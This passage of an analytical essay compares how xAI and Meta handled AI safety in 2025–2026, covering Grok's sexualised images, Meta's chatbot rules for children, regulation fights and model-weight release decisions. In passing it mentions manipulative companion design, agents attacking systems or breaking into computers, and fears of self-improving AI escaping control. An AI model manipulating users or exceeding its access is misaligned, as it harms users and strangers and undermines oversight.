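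This conduct concerns truth, since a realistic photograph of something that never happened is a kind of lie about the person in it, though Musk could say that he worries about bigger things, such as extinction. It also shows that xAI was trying to keep people talking to Grok in 2025. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk championed a measure of the time they spent doing so, called "user active seconds". xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, with the instruction "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION". In its model card that August, xAI listed the ability to manipulate users among the things it was trying to minimise, but the test it reported was whether Grok gives in to a user's wrong answer on a factual question, which doesn't measure whether a chatbot feigns jealousy to keep somebody talking.

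### What regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It could therefore pursue the social network where the images spread but not the company that made the tool, although Musk controlled both. Ofcom then used its own test accounts to examine how X and Grok behaved.

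By mid-October Ofcom had made no finding about the images. It had narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had already discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, which X fixed immediately. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

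The European Commission opened its own inquiry in January and had not resolved it by 3 December. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that same week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

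SpaceX was more candid with its investors than Musk had been with the public. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that in its IPO filing, the company named allegations about explicit images as a risk and said it had previously lost access to some markets. It also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer filters by design. Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about sexualised images.

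### "Everyone's job is safety"

Two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok, had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's small size is the hardest part of xAI's known conduct to reconcile with Musk's odds, because this team worked on large-scale danger.

The small group then lost its leaders. In early December 2025, just before the images spread, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and Grok's behaviour announced that they were leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026. By then half of the founding team had gone.

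Musk said he had let some people go in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. They said colleagues had grown tired of the focus on sexual content and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, a phrase also quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*. According to CryptoRank, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX build the safest cars and rockets without a large, separate safety department.

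He has a point about engineers, because when a company has a separate department, others can hand their worries to it and forget them. LeCun told Fridman much the same when discussing jet engines at General Electric. By xAI's own measurements, its tiny team and the engineers around it got Grok 4 to refuse almost every openly criminal request.

The images are the best evidence against him. When X's safety staff wanted to warn xAI about them, they had difficulty working out which team to contact. Even if safety is everyone's job, someone has to be responsible for responding to warnings. Rockets also differ from chatbots because SpaceX loses its own rocket when one explodes and needs a license from the American aviation regulator to launch, whereas the images Grok made harmed the strangers it undressed. Meanwhile, daily downloads of the app rose 72 percent in January compared with the same period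 in December.

xAI's later behaviour also suggests that it didn't quite believe Musk's answer. After the scandal it tried to recruit more people for the AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abuse and protect children.

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank, sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising concerns about AI's danger to humanity. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) noted that he filed the suit days before SpaceX's share sale. Kim's claims and the anonymous remarks to The Verge are only allegations. The figure of two or three people is better supported because it came from two sources, and the Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

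### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that covered one of the everyday harms Zuckerberg had put first. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say. It allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

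Meta confirmed that the document was real. Global News reported that Meta said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. The removal therefore took at most two weeks, not counting the time the rules had been in force before Reuters asked. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and version of the rules by 19 September, along with the names of those who had approved them. Democratic senator Ed Markey also wrote to Meta.

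Meta called the passage an error. Markey found this inexplicable, because the document gave repeated examples of chatbots talking to children, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. On this point Meta's failure is worse than xAI's, because the people responsible for catching such rules had reviewed and passed them, while xAI blamed changes that had escaped review.

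The law professor Evelyn Douek, quoted in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself. Zuckerberg's model for AI safety was Meta's long experience of policing what people post on its networks. That experience is more useful for finding and removing other people's posts than for deciding what the company's own product should say to a 13-year-old.

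Zuckerberg also named fraud to Patel as an everyday harm. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these advertisements were shown billions of times in the European Union, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The case concerns advertising, not Meta's chatbots, and Meta can still contest it. But Meta had known about the problem for years and did not have to guess about future AI to recognize it.

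## Positions on regulation and slowing down

Ofcom and the European Commission investigated X and Meta for harm that had already happened. Musk, Zuckerberg and LeCun have also supported or opposed measures meant to prevent harm from AI. Some of these measures would have cost their companies money or delayed their work, so a leader's support for them is better evidence of what he believes.

| Date | Measure | Musk and xAI | Meta and its leaders |
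|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Musk signed | LeCun declined to sign |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Musk supported it | Meta opposed it |
| July 2025 | The European Union's code of practice | xAI signed one of three chapters | Meta refused |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | No clear public position | Meta called it a positive step |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's call for a slowdown | Musk agreed | Zuckerberg disagreed |
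| September 2026 | White House accord | SpaceX signed | Zuckerberg drafted it and Meta signed |

### The referee and the pause letter

In November 2023, Musk told Fridman that he wanted a referee for AI, but he didn't insist on giving it enforcement powers. His complaints about regulators just afterward may explain why. He said Tesla answers to more than a hundred regulatory agencies, and that a rocket launch was waiting for the American wildlife agency. He said officials there had once asked how likely a rocket was to hit a shark, but at first wouldn't release the data needed to calculate this, in case it reached people who hunt sharks for their fins. He also said SpaceX had to strap a seal to a board and play it sonic booms through headphones.

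These remarks suggest that Musk would support inspections of AI companies but oppose requiring a permit for each model. In May 2026, xAI accepted a form of inspection when it agreed to let the US Commerce Department test early versions of its models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Unlike Musk's referee, however, a government department might not warn the public.

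Musk had supported a much stronger measure that March, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Musk had already incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date.

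xAI could have obeyed the letter in full without changing its plans, because its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to pause. Musk's signature may still have been sincere. He had been warning about AI since at least 2014, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had no AI company to promote, signed too. But he would also have had reason to sign if he only wanted time to catch up.

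LeCun declined to sign the letter calling for a pause because he disagreed with its premise, and he argued publicly against a pause. Meta's short-term interests don't explain this well, because Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was weaker than GPT-4, so the company could have observed the pause and gained ground on OpenAI.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 is the clearest case of Musk backing a rule that would have restricted his own company. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

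On 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly voted, Musk wrote on X that this was "a tough call" but California should probably pass the bill. He said he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years, as with any technology that might endanger the public. The bill's annual auditor was similar to the referee he had described to Fridman.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Less than five months later, xAI released Grok 3, which probably exceeded the bill's threshold. The bill would also have required xAI to have a finished safety plan when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but xAI didn't finish one until six weeks later. Musk therefore supported a bill that could have burdened his own company, although it would have restricted OpenAI and Google too, and all he did to support it was write a post.

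Meta opposed the bill. In June 2024, Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the bill would make AI less safe by discouraging companies from publishing models. LeCun argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than research.

The bill created a real problem for Meta. The final version kept the original developer responsible for a modified copy of its model unless someone else spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so Meta would have remained responsible for a Llama that a stranger had made dangerous. But Zuckerberg's own test was that a company should ask what it can't mitigate before it publishes a model, and the bill would have held Meta liable if it judged wrongly.

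Meta was defending its future models more than its existing ones. A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well under half the threshold.

Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Meta called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation, but conceded little by doing so because it had already published a framework.

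### Money and lawsuits

Meta's political spending is stronger evidence of what it wants. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, the company set up a political committee to support California candidates who favoured light regulation of AI, and planned to put at least $20 million into it. Brian Rice, a Meta policy executive, said that California's approach could stifle innovation and endanger the state's lead in technology. A month later, the company started a national committee and objected to a patchwork of state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections that year, 65 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

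xAI went to court instead. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that this would expose trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. A federal judge refused to block the law the following March. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, again on free speech grounds.

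Neither law is mainly about catastrophe, so Musk can oppose both and still want a referee for dangerous models. The California case fits less well with his views on openness. He told Fridman that weights leave out some information, and a summary of the data would have given outsiders part of it.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

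Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Three other large American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the whole code.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts would badly harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. This is roughly what Musk's stated odds of catastrophe would predict, because the chapter he accepted is the one about severe risks. It committed xAI to assessing those risks and reporting on them to European officials at a time when its own safety policy was still a draft. But xAI rejected the two chapters that would have affected how it collects training data and what it discloses about it.

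### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it makes models more capable (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He wanted companies and countries to coordinate the slowdown. Amodei feared that AI systems that improve themselves could exceed their makers' ability to control them, and cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

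*'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and that Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right". Two months earlier, Musk had told The Economist that it would probably be better not to press a stop button. The two statements are compatible, since slowing down is different from stopping, but Musk didn't say how much slower he wanted to go or what SpaceX would do. Fortune reported three days later that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's "biggest expansion yet", and Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September.

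Supporting a coordinated slowdown doesn't oblige someone to slow down alone. Altman's company did take one costly step, though, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). SpaceX doesn't seem to have announced anything similar.

Zuckerberg answered Amodei on 15 September without naming him. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He gave two reasons why companies would do so:

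- **Customers:** People won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so a company that neglects this will fall behind.
- **Liability:** Companies that cause harm face large legal claims.

The argument about customers is good when an agent harms the customer, but much weaker when it harms other people. A criminal is happy with an agent that does what he asks, and even an honest customer may not notice that an agent has broken into somebody else's computer to finish a task.

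Liability does cover strangers, but courts are slow. Kitson (2026) notes in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* that Meta had agreed only that August to pay billions of dollars over claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Both networks had been running for well over a decade. Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1.5 trillion, its owners could lose at most 15 percent of that amount. If the accident killed everyone, there would be no one left to sue. Zuckerberg was relying on liability two years after Meta opposed a bill that would have let California sue over the largest harms.

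Zuckerberg's best evidence was Meta's delay of its Muse agent, which he said lasted several months and was meant to make the agent safer. He added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If safety was the reason, Meta made a real sacrifice, which Musk's three words did not require of SpaceX. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a product was delayed for safety or was just late. Zuckerberg also wanted more independent evaluators, from a wider range of organisations, and said Meta already used some.

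*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta also committed to using a significant majority of its computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. This partly addresses Amodei's main fear, but even a minority of Meta's computing power is enormous, and Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2025 that Meta was building research agents to advance Llama. *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that by late September he was still saying individual companies could pause if they had safety concerns.

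### Who gains when everyone slows down

Musk had a commercial reason to like the idea. In July 2026 he admitted that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). In November he reportedly told his staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*).

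But Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, argues that Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown because it would hinder Meta's efforts to catch up. Since being behind could motivate either position, it can't by itself explain why one leader said yes to a slowdown and the other said no.

Whether a slowdown helps a company that is behind depends on its design. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability and gains 10 points a month, while a follower's scores 70 and gains 12. The follower catches up after 15 months. If both have to work at half speed, the follower needs 30 months, so Barmann's explanation makes sense. If everyone must stop at 110, the leader gets there after one month and waits, and the follower catches up a little over two months later. The 2023 letter had a ceiling of this kind. In 2026, Musk didn't say which kind of slowdown he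 had in mind.

SpaceX also earns money from its competitors' growth. It rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), and Anthropic could pay it as much as $120.5 billion (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026)). A slowdown would hurt that business if Anthropic needed fewer computers as a result. Anthropic might not need fewer, because Amodei thinks companies are using only 5 or 10 percent of the value that existing models could provide, and serving more customers also takes computers. Musk's endorsement could therefore have cost SpaceX a great deal or made it money, depending on the terms, which are not known here.

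### The White House accord

Two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg drafted an AI industry pledge. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), and Zuckerberg circulated the draft before President Trump's lunch with technology executives on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role. Microsoft and Amazon sent leaders to the lunch but didn't sign.

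Under the one-page accord, companies are to monitor their models with an internal team, add technical controls, hire an outside auditor and have their boards review the results. It set no penalties and originally no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", and earlier the same day he had promised not to support guardrails that limit AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Zuckerberg said the accord was only a start, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

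Meta gave up little by signing the accord. It already used outside evaluators, and in August Zuckerberg had promised the board a say over safety criteria. SpaceX has to do more to comply, because xAI's safety team was tiny for most of 2025. An auditor could also check whether xAI follows its own policy, which outsiders can't do now because the policy is too vague.

The auditor still falls a little short of the referee Musk described, who would voice concerns publicly. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and Zuckerberg said the reports go to the boards. Musk and Zuckerberg control their boards, so directors who press an unwelcome finding may lose their seats.

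On 3 December the White House and six companies, including Meta and SpaceX, agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

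None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December, so neither company had missed one. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. SpaceX or Meta could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every deadline and still have no completed audit a year later.

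## Whether business interests explain the decisions better

The positions that Meta and xAI took on regulation often suited their businesses, and their decisions about weights may have too. On this explanation, a company publishes weights when it trails its rivals or gains from cheap shared tools, and withholds them once the model becomes a product it can sell, whatever its leader thinks about catastrophe.

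The programmer Joel Spolsky described part of the logic in a 2002 essay. He said software companies try to make whatever people use alongside their product as cheap as possible. Carmakers similarly benefit from cheap petrol. Meta sells advertising, and cheap, capable AI makes its apps more attractive. OpenAI sells access to models, so it loses customers when someone else offers a cheap, capable one.

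Suppose that publishing a model would save Meta $300 million in running costs and bring it $200 million worth of improvements from outside the company, while free copies would cost it $100 million in lost sales. Meta would then have a financial reason to publish. If it later built a business selling access, and free copies would cost it $900 million in sales, it would have a financial reason to stop, even though the model was no more dangerous.

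This explanation can fit opposite decisions. In April 2026 Meta was behind its rivals and also moving towards selling access to its model, so business interests could have explained either releasing the weights or withholding them. Splitting the explanation into two rules makes it easier to test.

| Decision | Companies publish when they are behind | Companies close what they sell and publish what they have replaced |
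|---|---|---|
| Meta publishes Llama 3.1 (2024) | Fits | Fits, since Meta didn't depend on selling access |
| Meta closes Muse Spark (April 2026) | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Meta publishes a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (October 2026) | Fits | Fits |
| xAI publishes Grok-1 (2024) | Fits | Doesn't fit, since Grok-1 was current |
| xAI publishes Grok 2 (2025) | Unclear, since Grok 4 was new and strong | Fits |
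| xAI keeps Grok 3 closed (2026) | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The rule about selling explains the decisions better, especially Meta's. But the part about replaced models is partly based on hindsight, so matching Muse Spark 1.2 is only weak evidence for it.

### Meta's commercial reasons

In the July 2024 letter that accompanied Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg again cited the billions of dollars Meta had saved by sharing its server designs, as quoted in Laptop Mag's *Mark Zuckerberg shares an important message about the future of AI*. Models are only partly comparable to servers, because Meta buys servers but doesn't buy Llama from anyone. If outsiders find cheaper ways to run Llama, many of those techniques would also work on a model Meta had downloaded from someone else.

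Zuckerberg also resents Apple and Google. He told Patel in 2024 that they take a lot of Meta's money, but that he was more upset when Apple refused to let Meta launch a feature. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would get the same power over AI. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes his letter as saying that Meta must avoid getting locked into "a competitor's closed ecosystem". This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but a closed Llama would have made it just as independent. Publishing the model helps only if it stops the rest of the industry from settling on a rival's closed one.

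In 2025 Zuckerberg told Patel he worried that other companies would go back to closed models if Meta stopped publishing its own. Meta then released no new open language model for more than a year, but OpenAI and several Chinese companies published open models anyway. Meta could therefore benefit from cheap, shared tools without contributing to them, so it had less to lose by keeping Muse Spark closed than Zuckerberg had feared.

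Llama 4's poor reception gave Meta another reason to change course. Patel pointed out that its Maverick version ranked only 35th on LM Arena. Meta then went on its hiring spree, and investors seemed to approve of the spending. On 30 July 2025, the day Zuckerberg published his letter about being careful what to open, Meta's shares rose by as much as 11 percent after it reported its earnings, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025). On that day's investor call, Zuckerberg also wondered whether publishing very large models would mainly help competitors.

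In December 2025, four months before Meta launched Muse Spark, Bloomberg's sources said that Meta was planning to close its future models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026). If the sources were right, Meta probably chose a closed release before it had the finished model's results on biological weapons, so those results probably weren't the original reason.

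Meta's shares jumped 6 percent on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Investors may have been pleased that the expensive new team had produced something, so the jump doesn't prove that they wanted a closed model.

Meta may also have planned the closure and the reopening together. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published two days before the launch, reported that Meta intended to open versions of its new models eventually but keep some of the largest ones proprietary. Meta first wanted to hold back some pieces and make sure the release would not create new levels of risk. Axios called the approach a hedge that was open enough to win over developers while protecting the edge Meta got from its biggest models.

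Alibaba had recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models closed too. By August, BNN Bloomberg was naming Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open models. So a Chinese company with different leaders seems to have turned to closed models and then back to open ones, much as Meta did, as we would expect if both were responding to the market.

Meta had new commercial reasons to publish by then. Its shares had fallen about 10 percent since January, and growing AI bills were making businesses more interested in open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models had fallen short. She adds that openness gives Meta a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg asked for such support in an essay he published that day, where he called for fewer restrictions on training data and defended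 distillation.

By October Meta also had a better model to sell. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company began offering Muse Wonder through its paid interface on October 12, three days before it published the Muse Spark weights.

### xAI's lawsuit, investors and customers

Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose by keeping GPT-4 secret and working for Microsoft's profit. His own company, xAI, was keeping its model, Grok, closed at the time. On 5 March OpenAI published old emails, including one from 2016 in which Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk had replied, "Yup." On 11 March Musk promised to open Grok, and xAI released Grok-1 on 17 March.

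Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI very likely affected when xAI released Grok's weights. He would have looked inconsistent if he had kept accusing OpenAI of secrecy while Grok stayed closed, and xAI solved that problem by releasing the weights of a base model that was hard to use. But more than three months before he sued, he had told Fridman that he was biased towards opening models, so the lawsuit and the release could both have come from a real belief in openness.

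That belief is harder to see in xAI's next actions. In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors, including xAI, that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. He said OpenAI should go back to being open-source and focused on safety. By then xAI had not published any weights for almost 11 months, and a week after the offer it launched Grok 3 as a closed model. It published Grok 2 that August, less than three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. Both of xAI's releases came when Musk's complaint about OpenAI risked seeming insincere, though with only two releases the timing may be a coincidence.

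Fundraising explains xAI's decisions less well. In May 2024, ten weeks after publishing Grok-1, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, and publicity from the release may have helped. But it raised another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026 without having just opened a model either time, so investors evidently didn't insist on openness.

Grok's market position doesn't fit the business explanation well either. The Information headlined its report on Musk's first address to the coding company Cursor "Grok Is Falling Behind". A company in that position could benefit from goodwill among developers, and xAI could easily earn some by publishing Grok 3, which is long out of date. Neglect seems to explain its failure to do so better than any commercial strategy.

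SpaceX's stock-market filing is better evidence about Grok's conduct than about its weights. The company warned investors about Grok's less filtered modes but still offered those modes, so it apparently thought their appeal was worth a known legal risk. This supports the view that commercial interests explain how xAI runs its chatbot, but it doesn't show how xAI would weigh sales against a catastrophe.

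### Evidence against a purely commercial reading

Meta's openness began long before Llama. Its researchers created PyTorch and gave it away, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard tool in 2020. Meta gained from others using the same tool, as it did with the servers, and it hardly competed with OpenAI at the time. But in 2022 Meta handed control of PyTorch, which its future rivals depended on, to the non-profit Linux Foundation.

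Zuckerberg has also defied investors before. He told Patel that he turned down $1 billion for Facebook in 2006 mainly because he believed in what he was building, and that he probably lacked the financial sophistication to work out what the company was worth. He later kept spending on virtual reality while Meta's share price fell. Because he controls the shareholder vote, investor pressure can't fully explain Meta's decisions about its weights.

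In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models, even though the Chinese ones were Meta's strongest competitors in open weights. A company that cared only about beating them might have asked Washington to keep them out. But Meta may also benefit from their availability. Zuckerberg had told Patel that developers can use distillation to combine the strengths of several open models, and Meta could do this too.

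Musk's generosity also predates xAI. In 2014 he promised that Tesla would not sue companies that used its patents in good faith, and xAI later let any competitor build on Grok-1. The money Meta and xAI spent on training was not much of a sacrifice, because they wanted the models anyway.

Zuckerberg was also open about his commercial reasons. He wrote in 2024 that selling access to models "isn't our business model" (quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). Business interests predict Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed well, but so does the economic condition he had given Patel.

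### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move somebody from one explanation towards another. For the two explanations here, it can be written as:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if business decides ÷ probability of the evidence if risk views decide)

Here, "risk views decide" means that Meta publishes a model unless Zuckerberg thinks it is too dangerous, and "business decides" means that Meta does whatever is more profitable. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses.

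Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for biological weapons before safeguards, so if concern about risk drove the decision, Meta might well have kept the weights closed. Assume a 50 percent chance of that. Meta would probably then have said that publishing the weights was dangerous, so the chance that it kept silent about the danger might be 30 percent. Together these give 15 percent. If business interests drove the decision, the chance of closed weights might be 60 percent and the chance of silence 75 percent, which gives 45 percent. On these assumptions, closed weights and silence together are three times as likely under the business explanation.

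Six months later, Meta published a more capable successor, just after launching a better closed model. Suppose that if Meta decided based on its views about risk, it had a 20 percent chance of publishing by then and a 50 percent chance that publication would have that timing, or 10 percent combined. If it decided based on business interests, suppose those chances were 50 and 80 percent, or 40 percent combined. On these assumptions, the reopening and its timing are four times as likely under the business explanation.

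Someone who began with even odds should now favour the business explanation by 12 to 1 (3 × 4), a probability of about 92 percent. Other inputs give quite different answers.

| Change to the inputs | Odds for business | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The reader begins at 4 to 1 in favour of risk views | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A company that closes a model for safety stays silent 60 percent of the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
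| A company led by risk views has a 60 percent chance of finding an adequate safeguard and publishing by October | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All three of these changes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Meta had already planned the reopening in April, so it is equally likely under both explanations | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The last row uses Axios' report from April. If Meta had already decided to publish the model later, provided it passed a safety check, the reopening is hardly separate evidence, and counting it in full would count the same decision twice.

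The example also leaves out a third possibility, that risk views set a limit and business decides everything within it. Meta would then refuse to publish a model it thought too dangerous, but would decide whether to publish the others on business grounds. If no Muse model reached that limit, Meta would act the same way under this explanation as under pure business. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the original figures give a probability of 4 percent for risk views alone and 48 percent for each of the other two. Nothing Meta did in 2026 helps to choose between those two, although the difference would matter a great deal if Meta ever built a truly dangerous model.

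### Executives' statements in other industries

Research outside AI gives some reason to doubt leaders' public commitments. In August 2019 about 180 American chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, promising to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal found in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* that the signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often than others in the same industries. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign, and only one of the 48 that answered said its board had.

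Zuckerberg and Musk can commit their companies much more easily than most of those executives could, so if they mean what they say, their statements should predict their companies' conduct better than usual.

It is hard to tell from words alone whether an executive is sincere. David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina (2012) built statistical models of executives' language on calls with investors, and tested whether the models could identify calls about accounts that later needed serious correction. The models beat random guessing by only 6 to 16 percent. The study didn't cover podcasts, which may reveal more because hosts such as Patel ask follow-up questions for an hour or longer.

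Meta and xAI can serve as counterexamples to sweeping claims. For example, xAI's tiny safety team refutes the idea that a leader who fears extinction will always run a careful company. But two companies are too few to show how often business interests outweigh a leader's views. If this happened at only half of all AI companies, it would still be true of both companies in a random pair a quarter of the time. Meta and xAI aren't a random pair either, because they attract attention through how much their leaders talk. Studying more releases by the same companies adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same two men have the final say each time.

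Comparing many AI companies with similar businesses but different leaders would be more informative. So would a case where a company could make money by publishing a model that it had found dangerous in its own tests.
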